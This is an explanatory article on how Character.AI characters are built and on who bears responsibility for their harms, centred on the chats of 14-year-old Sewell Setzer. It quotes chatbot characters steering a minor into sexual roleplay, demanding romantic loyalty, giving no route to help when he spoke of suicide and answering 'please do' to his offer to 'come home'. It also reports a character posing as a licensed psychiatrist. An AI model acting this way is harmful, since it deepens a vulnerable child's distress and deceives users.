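# User-written characters and romantic roleplay in assigning responsibility for Character.AI harms

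## What is a Character.AI character made of, and who writes each part?

Character.AI is a website and mobile app where people chat with characters, which are chatbots that play a celebrity, a cartoon figure, a therapist, a romantic partner or someone a user has invented. Anyone with an account can make a character by filling in a form, and can let other people chat with it. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, in 2021, after working as engineers at Google on LaMDA, an earlier program for open-ended conversation. The website opened on about 16 September 2022 and the mobile app on about 23 May 2023, according to the Kentucky Attorney General's complaint in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), a consumer-protection suit. The state counts more than 20 million monthly users.

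Parents and states have sued Character.AI over harm they attribute to its characters. The best-known case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in February 2024. In response, the company has stressed that users create the characters. The authorship defence is the argument that harmful characters are the work of the users who wrote or steered them, not of the company. Whether it holds up depends partly on which pieces of text and software produce a given line of a character's dialogue, and who wrote them.

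### The model behind the characters

The company uses a shared set of language models to generate the replies of all its characters, so no character has its own program. A language model is a program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible word or fragment of a word is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), a suit over characters that pose as doctors, gives much the same account.

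The probabilities depend on the model's weights, usually billions of numbers, which are set during training. In the first stage, called pre-training, the developer feeds the model books, articles, computer code and social media posts and adjusts the weights until its predictions improve. After this stage, the model can continue almost any text in almost any voice. Post-training then shapes its manner, limits and default behaviour. The developer trains the model further on chosen conversations, or adjusts the weights to make replies that people preferred more likely.

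Everything else that bears on a reply arrives as context, meaning all the text the model reads before it writes its next message: the company's instructions, the character's written description, stored memories and the recent chat. In symbols, if a reply consists of the words w1, w2, w3 and so on, then

P(reply) = P(w1 | context, weights) × P(w2 | context, w1, weights) × P(w3 | context, w1, w2, weights) × …

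The weights appear in every factor. They are the same for every user of a given model and stay fixed during a chat. What a creator writes about a character enters the expression only as part of the context and does not change the weights.

The formula shows where each contribution enters, but not how much each one matters. The creator's part is not necessarily small, because a few words of context, such as a request to answer in verse, can change a reply completely. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, the suit brought by Setzer's mother, the plaintiff alleges that custom characters rely primarily on the company's programming and training data. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida recounted this allegation in its May 2025 order on a motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true, so it is not yet a finding.

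### One message, followed through the system

Suppose a creator wants a lighthouse keeper called Orla. The creator enters her name and a short description that tells other users what to expect. For a real character named in the Pennsylvania suit, Emilie, the description reads "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." The creator also writes a greeting, which appears as Orla's first message in every new chat.

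The definition is the text in which a creator describes the character at length, and it can include sample dialogue. Part of it can stay hidden from other users. A description such as "Orla is gruff" states a trait, while ten lines of gruff dialogue give the model a pattern to continue. The definition is optional in practice, since the company has offered a quick mode that produces a working character in under a minute and has treated custom definitions as an advanced technique. A character made in quick mode runs on a name, a line or two of text and the model.

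The length limits for these texts are not entirely clear, and the figures come mostly from outside the company. VideoSDK, a software company that lists Character.AI in a directory, gives a limit of 32,000 characters (letters, spaces and punctuation) for the definition, including example dialogue. RoboRhythms, an unofficial blog, claims that the service processes only the first 3,200 characters. Both could be true if the form accepts more text than the model receives, in which case nine-tenths of a full-length definition would have no effect on how the character behaves. A user petition, *Raise the Greeting Limit on Character.AI*, puts the limit for greetings at 2,048 characters.

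Somebody else now opens a chat with Orla. This person can adopt a user persona, an identity to play in the conversation, such as a shipwrecked sailor. Chatbot Manager's *V2 AI Character Cards, Additions to V1*, another unofficial source, reports complaints from users that the persona's text is limited to 750. The user then sends a first message as the sailor.

The company's software then builds the context. A post by Character.AI engineer James Groeneveld, which survives in Chinese translation as *在 Character.AI 的提示词设计*, lists the ingredients, including the kind of chat, the experiments the company is running, the characters involved, various attributes of the user, pinned memories, the user persona and the entire conversation so far. Company staff write a template with slots for these items, and the software fills in the slots for each message, billions of times a day. Because the context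 depends partly on experiments, two people who chat with the same Orla on the same afternoon may have different company text around her definition.

The software resends the conversation with each message because the model retains nothing between messages. ZenML's *Scaling a High-Traffic LLM Chat Application to 30,000 Messages Per Second* (2023), a summary of a talk by a Character.AI engineer, reports that each part of the template has a priority. (ZenML dates it 2023, though the engineer refers to a deal made in August 2024.) When the text exceeds the available space, the software cuts the less important parts first and never removes the character's definition. In a chat that runs for months, the creator's text therefore stays in place while the oldest exchanges drop out, unless a memory feature brings them back.

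The same engineer described a bug that shows what the user's part contributes. To save computing costs, the company stores the model's intermediate calculations and reuses about 95 per cent of them for the next message. After a rewrite, the software left the user's messages out of this store, so from the second reply onwards the model was in effect continuing a conversation made up only of the character's own lines. The replies were still coherent, and every automated test passed. Engineers noticed a problem when new models that should have been much better scored no better than the old ones, or worse, in trials with users, and they needed three months to find the cause. The bug was close to an accidental swap test, which changes one contributor and holds the others fixed to see which of them changes the behaviour. Nobody published the chats, so the bug shows only that a character could keep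 talking plausibly with most of the user's words missing, and that users liked it less.

Character.AI told Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, that from July to September 2025 it filtered both users' messages and the model's replies. It checked messages with lists of banned keywords and with classifiers, which are programs that sort text into permitted and forbidden, and it checked replies with classifiers. When a filter removed a reply, the user saw a pop-up warning about the rules. Users who gave an age under 18 got a model with additional guardrails, stricter classifiers and a narrower choice of characters. So a character open to both age groups ran on two different models with the same definition. eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* summarises the company's answers, which eSafety did not test.

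If nothing stops it, Orla's reply appears on the sailor's screen and joins the stored conversation, where it becomes part of the context for everything that follows.

### Regenerating, rating and editing replies

A user who dislikes a reply can swipe for another. The model draws each word from a set of probabilities, so the same context can yield many different replies. The company sells subscribers a faster version of swiping called "Super Swipes". Repeated swiping makes rare replies more likely to appear. If a model produces a certain kind of reply 5 per cent of the time, a user who looks at 20 versions has a 64 per cent chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.95^20, assuming the draws are independent). Only the reply that the user keeps then enters the context.

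The model composed every word of that line, using weights the company chose, and the user picked it from twenty replies. A defender of the company can say that the user went looking for it. A critic can answer that the model had to generate the line before the user could pick it, and that the company built the button for requesting more replies. Both are right about the facts, so a transcript that omits the swiped-away replies can mislead in either direction.

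Character.AI has let users rate replies with stars, and has told creators that these ratings gradually influence how a character responds. The company also uses this feedback to train its models. The engineer in ZenML's summary said a strong post-training team works with preference data from the product, and Character.AI told eSafety that it used both individual and collective chat histories to fine-tune its models (fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works). A less authoritative source, an unofficial set of technical notes titled *Character.AI*, also lists users' edits among the learning signals. Users therefore have some collective influence on the models' weights, but the company decides which chats go into the training data and what the training rewards.

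Editing is the user's most direct form of control. A user can open a message that the character sent and rewrite it. Suppose Orla said "Dry your coat by the stove" and the user playing the sailor changes this to "I have waited years for you". The stored conversation now holds the second sentence under Orla's name, and the software includes that version in the next context. The model has no other record of the chat, so it calculates what an Orla who has declared her love would say next. The edited reply therefore counts as the character's own earlier words and makes similar replies more likely, without the user having to edit those too.

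One edit can thus influence a long stretch of dialogue that the model wrote unaided. Depending on its post-training, the model may have Orla carry on enthusiastically with the declaration or change the subject. The visible chat is therefore not enough to establish who wrote what. That also requires the company's records of which messages the user rewrote, and when.

The table sets out the parts and the people behind them.

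| Component | Who writes it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from pre-training | The company, or an outside developer whose model it uses | The company, by retraining or switching models |
| Post-training | The company, partly with data from users' chats and ratings; outside developers for models that they had already tuned | The company |
| Template and instructions | The company | The company, including through experiments on some users |
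| Name, description and greeting | The creator | The creator |
| Definition and sample dialogue | The creator | The creator |
| User persona | The user in the chat | The same user |
| User's messages | The user in the chat | The same user |
| Character's replies | The model | The user, by regenerating or editing; the company, by filtering |
| Pinned memories | The user selects them from the chat | The user; the company decides how they enter the context |
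| Filters | The company | The company |

The person who creates a character and the user who chats with it are often different people, which the phrase "user-created" obscures. A teenager who chats with a stranger's character has written none of its definition and may not be able to see all of it.

### How many characters there are, and who made them

Published counts of Character.AI characters differ by a factor of more than ten. The Pennsylvania Department of State says users have created over 18 million, citing a statistics website. The Kentucky Attorney General gives more than 100 million as of August 2025, from a press report. ZenML puts the number at over 200 million. The chipmaker AMD, in a 2026 case study about Character.AI as a customer, says "tens of millions". Some counts may include private or abandoned characters and others only public ones, but none comes with a definition,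 so choosing between them is close to arbitrary.

Users did not make all of the characters, which matters more for the authorship defence. Kentucky alleges that the company itself created many of them, some in response to demand and market trends and some for brand and holiday marketing, although ZenML calls the characters community-created. For those the company made, it wrote the creator's share of the text as well as its own. Neither side has published the proportion, so whether a user or an employee filled in the form has to be established case by case.

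### Which models have played the characters

For its first two years the service ran on models the company had built from scratch. ZenML reports that the company controlled the whole process from pre-training to post-training, and that this freedom shaped the design. For example, engineers adopted one cost-saving change to the architecture after establishing that it did not hurt users' engagement much. The company later described a family of in-house models called Kaiju. According to Ellis's (2025) summary of that description in *Character.AI's Kaiju*, the models came in three sizes, with 13, 34 and 110 billion weights, and were fine-tuned and then trained on user feedback before release. An optional classifier judged whether the user's input was safe. Ellis gives no dates for the three sizes.

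In August 2024 Character.AI made a deal with Google. AI Engineer's company profile, *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*, describes a non-exclusive licence to the company's language-model technology of the time, for which Google's parent Alphabet paid $2.7 billion in cash and cancelled convertible instruments. Google did not buy the company, but according to ZenML it hired 32 of the company's researchers, including the entire pre-training team. In a statement quoted on Willison's blog on 2 August (Willison, 2024), Character.AI said it saw an advantage in "making greater use of third-party LLMs [large language models] alongside our own" and would put the resources it saved into post-training and new products.

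Figures the company gave the Australian regulator a year later show the shift. Of the models in service at the end of September 2025, about 33 per cent were its own, 52 per cent were commercial models already fine-tuned by their makers, and 15 per cent were models that members of open platforms had fine-tuned and shared. These are shares of models, not chats, and they include models that write no dialogue, such as those for audio or safety checks, so they do not show that outside models wrote two-thirds of the dialogue. In December 2025, *Character.ai Unveils Efficient Techniques for Large-Scale Pretraining* (Kim, 2025) reported that the company had moved its focus to building on open-source models. According to AMD, by 2026 at least one live deployment ran on Qwen3-235B, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

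When a character runs on an outside model, the developer who trained the original weights is another possible author. eSafety says a provider in this situation can still fine-tune the model, filter inputs and check outputs, and remains responsible for doing so. In its own announcement, the company said it planned to spend more on post-training, which also suggests that it still shapes the model.

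Any claim about how "Character.AI's model" behaves therefore needs a date. A researcher who tests a character in 2026 may be testing different weights from those used in 2023, even if the character's creator has not changed its definition. Setzer died about five months before the Google deal, so the characters he chatted with ran on models that Character.AI had trained entirely itself.

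## What passed between Sewell Setzer and the Daenerys character, and who wrote it?

Sewell Setzer used Character.AI for ten and a half months. He talked mainly to characters from the television series *Game of Thrones*, especially one based on Daenerys Targaryen, a princess who commands dragons. His mother, Megan Garcia, first heard of the app from a detective the day after he died. Garcia, a lawyer, then reset his password and recovered some of the chats (Barron, 2025, *A Teen in Love With a Chatbot Killed Himself*).

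Much of the public evidence consists of extracts that one side chose. Garcia's complaint reproduces some, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida repeated several in its May 2025 order, and Barron published others from the logs. The extracts remain allegations or press reports because no court has made findings about who wrote which line.

### From April 2023 to February 2024

Setzer downloaded the app on 14 April 2023, soon after his fourteenth birthday. His parents had his passcode, limited his screen time and had linked his Apple account to his mother's email. He tried various characters, including a teacher called Mrs. Barnes and a "licensed CBT therapist" (cognitive behavioural therapy). By the summer, according to Barron, he was chatting with Daenerys almost every day.

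Over the same months, he quit the junior varsity basketball team and spent more time alone in his bedroom. On 31 August his school gave him his first demerit, after he fell asleep in class following a very long session on the app the day before. He received two more in September and seven in October. At some point he began paying $9.99 a month for the premium version.

Setzer's parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. Garcia alleges that the therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media. On 23 February 2024, after he talked back to a teacher, his parents confiscated his phone until the end of the school year. He searched the house for it and tried to reach the app through his mother's Kindle and work computer, according to The Dispatch. On 28 February he found the phone, exchanged a few last messages with Daenerys and died by suicide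 at age 14.

The court order dates those messages to 28 February 2025. This must be a misprint, because Garcia (2024) filed her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* in October 2024, and it gives the date of death as 28 February 2024.

Roose, a *New York Times* columnist who drew on the chat logs and Setzer's journal in October 2024, reports that Setzer was diagnosed with mild Asperger's syndrome as a child. His mother told Roose that he had no serious behavioural or mental health problems before. This sequence fits her claim that the app harmed him, but it would also fit if he relied on the app more as he grew unhappy for other reasons. The dates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

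### Who made the Daenerys character?

Character.AI told Roose that a user had created the Daenerys character, without permission from HBO, the network behind the series. Roose's column does not name the user. Roose does not quote the character's definition, and the court's account of the chats does not include it, so it does not appear to have become public.

Barron describes the character as possessive and hypersexual. Its creator could have written those traits into the definition, or could have typed little more than the name and left the model to fill in the rest from whatever its training text contained about the series. The surviving chats would look much the same either way, which leaves a serious gap in the evidence about where the traits came from.

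Setzer may also have created characters himself. In a September 2025 court filing, his parents' lawyers wrote that he had "created characters that produced sexually explicit exchanges" and messages encouraging self-harm, but they did not say which characters they meant. The filing, about whether the Florida court had jurisdiction over Character.AI co-founder Noam Shazeer, is attached to *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (Garcia, 2025), her written statement to a US Senate subcommittee.

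The company's phrase "a user" could include Setzer. If he wrote the Daenerys definition, the authorship defence would be much stronger, because he would have created the character he was chatting with. But the company told Roose that Setzer had probably edited some replies, and it would have had at least as much reason to mention that he had made the character, if he had. A stranger seems the more likely author, though this inference rests on the company not saying that Setzer was.

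Garcia testified to the senators about a single "companion" chatbot that acted as a romantic partner and also posed as a licensed psychotherapist, but the court order lists these as separate characters. Her description makes sense if the chatbot is the company's software, which played every part, and the order's makes sense if each character is a separate thing with its own creator, as the company presents them.

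### Who wrote the romantic messages?

The early chats best show who introduced what, because little conversation had built up before them. In one, the character Mrs. Barnes began by telling Setzer that he had behaved badly in class, a line that was probably the creator's greeting. Setzer asked for a second chance. The character's next reply steered the scene towards sexual punishment, and he went along with it. In the part Barron quotes, nothing Setzer had typed up to then was sexual, though the hidden part of the character's definition may have been.

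A chat between Setzer and another *Game of Thrones* character, Rhaenyra Targaryen, followed a similar course. Setzer used a user persona called Jaeden, a member of Rhaenyra's family. According to the extract in the court order, his opening messages expressed a nephew's affection for an aunt. The character's replies made the scene romantic, and his later messages went further than the character's.

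Setzer, using the persona Daenero, supplied more of the material in his chats with Daenerys. Barron reports that he imagined her as both his sister and his lover, which has some basis in the fictional family's history, and that the character accepted this. He often went straight into explicit scenes. When he declared his love, the character replied, "I feel that this is pure happiness." A defender of the company can fairly say that by the summer Setzer was asking for this kind of chat. A critic can reply that he was 14, that characters on the same app had introduced sexual themes to him in the spring, and that the model kept producing what he asked for.

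The request for loyalty is harder to trace to Setzer. In the court's extract, he promises to keep living and try to get back to Daenerys, and asks the character not to hurt itself either. The character agrees and asks him to promise "one more thing". He says he will do anything and asks what it is. The character tells him to stay faithful and adds, "Don't entertain the romantic or sexual interests of other women."

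Setzer's offer to do anything invited some demand, but he did not suggest this one. The romantic jealousy may have come from the character's definition, from earlier chats or from how the model usually plays a lover. Judging by the published text, the model generated the wording. Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*, a summary by one of the groups representing his parents, treats the request as part of a pattern of manipulation. The extract's four messages are too few to show a pattern, but Barron, who read more of the logs, also called the character possessive.

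### What did the company say about edited replies?

When a user rewrites a character's message, Character.AI marks it with an "edited" tag. After Roose asked for comment, the company reviewed Setzer's account and told Roose that some of the character's more sexual and graphic replies had been edited, presumably by Setzer.

As Roose reports it, the company's claim covers only "some" replies, all of them sexual and graphic. Roose gives no number or dates. The claim does not cover the replies about suicide, the request for loyalty or the final exchange, and the company does not disclose what the edited replies said before. Setzer may have made a mild reply explicit, or reworded one that was already explicit. Only the original versions would show which he did, and the difference matters a great deal in deciding who wrote the sexual content.

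Roose adds that most of the messages Setzer received were not edited. Roose also opened his own account and had many of the same kinds of conversation, including chats about depression and self-harm. This was a rough test, because he ran it months after Setzer's death and the model may have changed by then. But it suggests that a user did not have to rewrite a character's lines to get such conversations.

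Still, because edited replies stay in the context, a few explicit edits early in a chat could have influenced hundreds of later, untagged replies. They could not have influenced earlier chats, and they could have influenced chats with other characters only if a memory feature carried the text across.

Garcia's testimony does not mention editing, so it does not answer this claim. She told the senators that the company's chatbot "was programmed to engage in sexual roleplay" and attached examples of explicit messages her son had received. Michigan Public (2024) asked about editing that December in connection with a later lawsuit, but it reported a response from lawyers for other children's parents, which does not settle anything about Setzer's account.

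The company made no such point in its public condolences of 23 October 2024, at least in the part quoted by the AI Incident Database (2024). That part expressed sorrow at the loss of a user and linked to new safety measures for under-18s. The company later announced that minors would no longer be able to edit replies. The press report *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* notes that editing had let users add content the service might otherwise block, which supports the company's account in one respect. The change also confirms that the company controlled the feature and could withdraw it from children.

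### How did the characters reply when he spoke of suicide?

In September 2023, Setzer opened a chat with a therapist character called "Are-you-feeling-okay" and wrote that he was thinking of ending his life. The character asked him not to, told him to think of the happy times ahead, and suggested that he talk to family or friends or contact a suicide hotline. Setzer answered, "You really don't understand."

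This exchange, which Barron published two years later, is evidence that the company's model could produce a sensible reply. It also allows a rough comparison between characters, since the user and the company's technology were the same. Daenerys did not refer Setzer to a hotline in any of the published extracts. However, his words differed, the Daenerys chats had a long romantic history, and the model may have changed between chats. The comparison still suggests that the text given to the model affected whether he got practical advice. The company could have required every character to give that advice, whatever its creator had written.

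Roose quotes an undated chat in which Setzer told the Daenerys character that he sometimes thought about killing himself. The character asked why he would do that, told him not to talk that way and said, "I won't let you hurt yourself, or leave me." It said it would die if it lost him. Setzer replied that perhaps they could die together and be free together.

The character was discouraging him here, but as a frightened lover would. It offered its own feelings as a reason to live and didn't direct him to any person or service for help. Setzer wrote the most alarming line, which linked death to being together. But that line built on the character's remark about dying without him, so their contributions are hard to separate.

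At another point the character itself brought up suicide. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* quotes a screenshot in which the character promises not to hate Setzer for his answer and asks, "Have you actually been considering suicide?" A worried friend might ask the same thing, so how damning the question is depends largely on what came next. According to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*, the suit says that the character also asked whether he had a plan and that he admitted he did.

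The worst allegation is that when Setzer expressed doubts about the plan, the character replied that these were no reason not to go through with it. Sportskeeda, an entertainment and sports site, relays this from a *USA Today* report on the complaint. If the line is genuine and unedited, the model produced a sentence encouraging suicide, and the danger is clear however "home" is interpreted. But the court's summary of the chats omits the line, and the surrounding messages would matter because the same character discouraged him elsewhere.

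Tech Justice Law goes further and claims that the system "repeatedly steered the conversation back to suicide" and to "shifting", or moving from this world into another dimension. The published extracts are more mixed. The character brought up suicide in at least one, Setzer did so in others, and in two a character urged him to stay alive.

Garcia told the senators that when her son confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never said that it was not human and that he needed to talk to a human who could help. The published Daenerys chats are consistent with this, but another character he used, "Are-you-feeling-okay", did send him to other people. Garcia also said that the platform had no mechanism to protect him or to notify an adult, a claim that does not depend on what any character said. Roose found that the company's pop-up messages about a suicide hotline were not active in February 2024.

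### What did "come home" mean?

Barron writes that late in 2023 Setzer began to talk of "coming home" to Daenerys, the phrase that ended their last chat. In the lines Barron quotes, Setzer apologises for taking so long and promises that everything will be fine once they are together. The character tells him to get there as quickly as possible and then to "come home". Setzer had introduced the reunion, but in these lines at least, the character is the first to use the word "home".

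The talk then turned to romance and to the demand that he ignore other women. Barron quotes that demand in the same words as the court order, so the two extracts probably come from one conversation. If so, Setzer spoke of getting back to Daenerys in the same message where he promised to keep living. At that time, "home" could have meant the character's world, which he might reach by shifting, or the next chat, rather than death.

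On 28 February 2024 he promised Daenerys that he would come home. The character replied, "Please come home to me as soon as possible, my love." He asked, "What if I told you I could come home right now?" The character answered, "... please do my sweet king." The court order, Roose and Barron agree on the substance but differ slightly in punctuation and in which words they include.

On one reading, the model was only continuing a love story in which two lovers had been apart and one offered to return at once, so the most natural reply was yes. These four messages do not mention death. The same character had told Setzer not to hurt himself when he spoke explicitly of suicide, which makes it less likely that the model was continuing an established pattern of urging him to die. A language model can write "please do" without grasping what a boy is about to do, as long as the context makes those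 words probable.

Setzer had already told at least two characters that he was thinking of suicide, and he had suggested to this one that they die together. On the rival reading, a person who remembered those messages would have understood the question about coming home differently, and a safe system would have left the story at that point, addressed him as a real person and directed him to help.

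It is uncertain how much of this was in the model's context. Long chats lose their oldest exchanges, and Setzer sent messages dozens of times a day, so his earlier words about suicide may have dropped out by February, or they may have been in a separate chat. However, Setzer appears as Daenero in both the chat about dying together and the last exchange, so the two could be parts of the same long role-play. The five days without his phone would not have removed anything from the context, because its limit depends on the length of the text, not the time that has passed.

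The second reading does not depend on the model's context, though. The company's records could hold messages that the model no longer received. A separate program could have detected that an account had mentioned suicide and changed how every character treated that user from then on. That would have been the company's decision, since no creator could have made such a change by writing a definition.

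The keyword pop-ups that the company introduced later are a weaker remedy. They respond to terms connected with self-harm, and the four quoted messages contain none, so a pop-up probably would not have appeared on the last night. One could have appeared months earlier, when Setzer used explicit words, but even that is uncertain because Roose's own chats about self-harm in 2024 triggered no pop-up.

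Some of the people who built Character.AI knew that chatbots had trouble responding to indirect mentions of suicide. Former Google employees told Barron that engineers working on Meena, a chatbot Shazeer and De Freitas had helped build at Google, could get a suitable reply when a user mentioned suicide explicitly. Metaphors and euphemisms, which people in distress often use, were much harder. Romal Thoppilan, Meena's head of safety, wrote a memo on how the model should handle such situations and later joined Character.AI. This doesn't prove that the company could have caught Setzer's last messages, but it suggests that the failure was foreseeable.

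Both readings can therefore be true. The model may have continued a love story with no sign of death in its most recent lines, and the system around it may still have failed a boy whose earlier messages gave a clear warning. The first reading explains how the reply came about, but it does not make Setzer the reply's author or settle whether the company should have stopped the story long before.

An unpublished message that Setzer sent to his character minutes before his death could change this picture. His parents' lawyers call it the most significant evidence so far in their September 2025 filing, but its wording is blacked out, as is part of Shazeer's testimony about it. Garcia told the Senate that her lawyers had seen her son's final statements but that she had not been allowed to, because the company claims them as trade secrets. The innocent reading of "home" would survive if the message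 was as ambiguous as the rest, but it would be very difficult to defend if Setzer wrote plainly about dying and the character's "please do" came after that.

The complete logs would also show which replies carry the "edited" tag and their original text, how many alternatives Setzer swiped away, and whether the chats about suicide were part of the same conversation as the last chat. The character's definition would show how much of the jealousy and romance its creator had asked for. The lawyers' filing cites spreadsheets of the chats, so they have at least part of this material. The parties have since agreed to settle, so a trial is unlikely to make it public.

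## What does Character.AI claim when it says that users create the characters?

In October 2024, Character.AI told Roose that a user had created the Daenerys character. It used similar words in May 2026, after Pennsylvania sued it over characters that posed as doctors. "User-created" can stand for four claims, any of which can be true while the rest are false: that a user wrote the character, that the person chatting steered it, that everything characters say is fiction and labeled as such, or that the company hosts too many characters to check each one.

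### The company's statements from 2024 to 2026

Garcia filed her suit on 22 October 2024. On the same day, according to the Kentucky Attorney General, Character.AI announced a pop-up with a suicide helpline, which certain phrases would trigger, and changes to the models that served minors. It also revised the disclaimer in every chat to remind users that the AI was not a real person.

Around that time, fans complained that some of their favourite characters had vanished. TechRadar's *Why your favorite fictional AI friends are vanishing from Character.AI* quoted the company's reply that "we conduct proactive detection and moderation of user-created Characters" and that it removes those that break its terms of service. The company used "user-created" here while claiming to monitor the characters closely.

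Two more families sued in Texas on 9 December 2024. Three days later, Character.AI announced that users under 18 could no longer create public characters and would have access only to characters its safety staff had reviewed. It also promised a stronger warning against relying on characters with "therapist" or "doctor" in their names for professional advice, but did not ban them.

Disney sent Character.AI a cease-and-desist letter in September 2025, objecting to the use of its characters and to how chatbots playing them treated children. Character.AI replied that rights holders decide how people may interact with their property, that it acts quickly on their requests, and that it had removed the characters, according to Mezha's *Character.AI видаляє персонажів Disney після офіційного листа від компанії*, a Ukrainian news report.

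On 29 October 2025, under pressure over teenagers' safety, the company announced an end to open-ended chat for under-18s. Fortune (2025) reported that it wanted to set a precedent that still offered young users "opportunities to discover, play, and create". In January 2026 it agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others. In a joint statement quoted by ABC 17 News, Character.AI and the families' side said the company had taken "innovative and decisive steps" on AI safety and teenagers.

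Pennsylvania sued Character.AI on 1 May 2026 and announced the suit four days later. The company declined to discuss the case, but Engadget's *Pennsylvania is suing Character.AI over chatbots that pretend to be licensed doctors* reports a general statement from a spokesperson that the site's "user-created Characters" were fictional and meant for entertainment and roleplay. The spokesperson added that prominent disclaimers in every chat remind users that a character is not a real person and to treat everything it says as fiction. Other disclaimers warn against relying on characters for professional advice. The company made the same point about fiction to the Associated Press, according to PhillyVoice (2026).

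When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*).

Across these two years, the company defended itself mostly by pointing to the fiction label and its own safety work. It suggested only once that the person chatting had shaped the replies, when it told Roose that Setzer had probably edited some of them. It does not appear to have said outright that it has too many characters to check, but that argument is still worth considering because the size of the service makes it an obvious defense.

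### A user wrote the character

This claim is probably true of most characters, in the sense that a user filled in the form. It can also matter a lot. If a user wrote the one-line description that made Emilie a psychiatrist, that user, not an employee, decided that the character would pose as a medical professional. Without that description, Pennsylvania might not have found a character claiming to be a doctor.

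But while users write a character's description, the model generates its replies. Emilie gave the state's investigator a false licence number, though the published description contains no number. The Kentucky Attorney General argues that harmful dialogue "originates from Defendants' own system and training" and that the company controls the model's design, filters and training. The company once used similar language. In a copy of its Safety Center archived four days before Setzer died, it promised that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others", which covers everything the product generates, regardless of who described the character.

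A defender could answer that a psychiatrist would have a licence number, so the model only supplied a detail that the role implied. This reasonably explains why the number appeared, but it also means that the model fills in what the creator leaves out. The company can train a model to keep playing a doctor in a story but refuse to offer a real user a licence number.

The claim that users create the characters is false for those the company made. Kentucky alleges that the company designed these characters to follow demand and so keep people, including children, on the service. If so, the company also chose which kinds of characters to offer. PYMNTS's *Character AI Files for Bankruptcy and Signs $20 Million Disney Deal* (2026) reports that some of the premade characters came from other companies' fiction, though it gives no source.

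The company could fairly reply that Kentucky's complaint does not link any character the company made to a child's death, or contradict its account that a user made Daenerys. The allegation therefore weakens the general phrase "user-created Characters" more than it weakens the company's defence in Setzer's case.

### The person chatting steered it

Two people can have very different conversations with the same character, as when one asks Daenerys about dragons and the other asks her to be his lover. The user picks the character, adopts a persona, chooses the subject, swipes away unwanted replies and can rewrite the rest. On this view, neither the company nor the creator could have known where a particular chat would go, and the user was best placed to change its direction.

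The main difficulty is that some characters seem to have introduced harmful material without users steering them to it. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint cites a December 2025 report by the television programme *60 Minutes* on Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who died by suicide in November 2023. According to the complaint, 10 to 20 characters initiated chats with her, and these chats were often sexually explicit.

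However, "initiated" is ambiguous because a character always speaks first, with its greeting. The complaint does not include enough of each conversation to show when it became sexual or who made it sexual. The characters may have started some of the sexual material and Juliana's replies may have encouraged more of it, as seems to have happened in several of Setzer's chats.

Even where users did steer the chat, the argument is awkward for the company, because the more their messages influence the chat, the more they reveal about the users. Juliana mentioned her intention to kill herself 55 times, according to the same report, and the app neither told her parents nor sought help. The company's terms also allowed children as young as 13 in most places, so it could expect some users to be too young to judge where a romantic or violent story was taking them.

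### Everything is fiction, and labelled as fiction

Readers can enjoy stories with murderers, abusers and doomed lovers without taking a villain's lines for the author's advice. A label outside the story can establish how they should treat everything inside it. Roose reported that when Setzer used Character.AI, a line above each chat stated that everything the characters said was made up. The October 2024 version emphasized that the AI was not a real person, and that December the company promised a more prominent version.

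The model's output can contradict the label. A 2025 risk assessment by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for children, warned that characters claimed to be real people, which could confuse users and encourage unhealthy attachments. Character.AI knew that users were sometimes unsure whether they were talking to a human. One of its help pages dealt with characters that began to talk as though a human were typing, and explained that "Characters are good at pretending to be real".

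A defender can argue that a character's insistence on being real is part of the fiction, which the label already covers. This argument is convincing for a user who understands the convention and wants a story, but less so for someone who opens a chat with a "psychiatrist" because they want treatment. This person sees a short notice from the company and then a long, confident and personal conversation that contradicts it.

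Setzer's case shows a different weakness in the disclaimer, which is a fairly good answer to the charge that the company deceived its users but a poor one to the charge that it let a chat deepen a child's distress. A disclaimer can correct the false belief that a character is human, but a person can know it isn't and still fall in love with it or feel that life without it is unbearable. The disclaimer also didn't give Setzer anyone to call.

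The description of characters as entertainment also fits badly with co-founder Noam Shazeer's prediction in January 2023 that the service would be "super super helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". The two statements don't strictly conflict, because fiction can comfort lonely people. But anyone who recommends a product to depressed people has reason to expect some depressed users and to plan for what they may say to it.

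### There are too many characters to vet

The number of characters supports the company's position. If an employee needed two minutes to read each character's description and definition, checking 18 million characters, the lowest published count, would take 600,000 hours, or about 300 years of full-time work. Checking 100 million would take nearly 1,700 years. The results would also not be very reliable, because a chat can turn harmful even when the character's definition is harmless, and a sinister definition may only produce an ordinary ghost story.

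But the company doesn't need to check every character. It could start with the most popular, since a character that nobody talks to can't do much harm. In November 2024, a journalist from the technology site *Futurism* posed as a 16-year-old and chatted with a character that promoted anorexia. The warning notice appeared only after the harmful advice and did not stop the chat. According to the Kentucky Attorney General, the character was one of many like it with tens of thousands of interactions. A character with that theme that was that popular would have been easy to find. A few weeks later, the company decided to offer minors only reviewed characters, which also suggests that it could check a useful selection.

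Because the characters share models, the company can also change how they respond to talk of suicide without reading any of their definitions. Adding characters does not increase the work this takes in the way it increases the work of reading definitions.

Staff review can fail, and general rules have drawbacks too. A strict filter may spoil harmless fiction, while a loose one may miss euphemisms. After the company had announced its safety changes, the *60 Minutes* researchers found that a character imitating an American football player chatted with a teenage participant about taking cocaine together. The size of the service can explain why one bad character stays online for a while, but it is a much less convincing explanation for similar failures across many characters.

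### What removing a character shows

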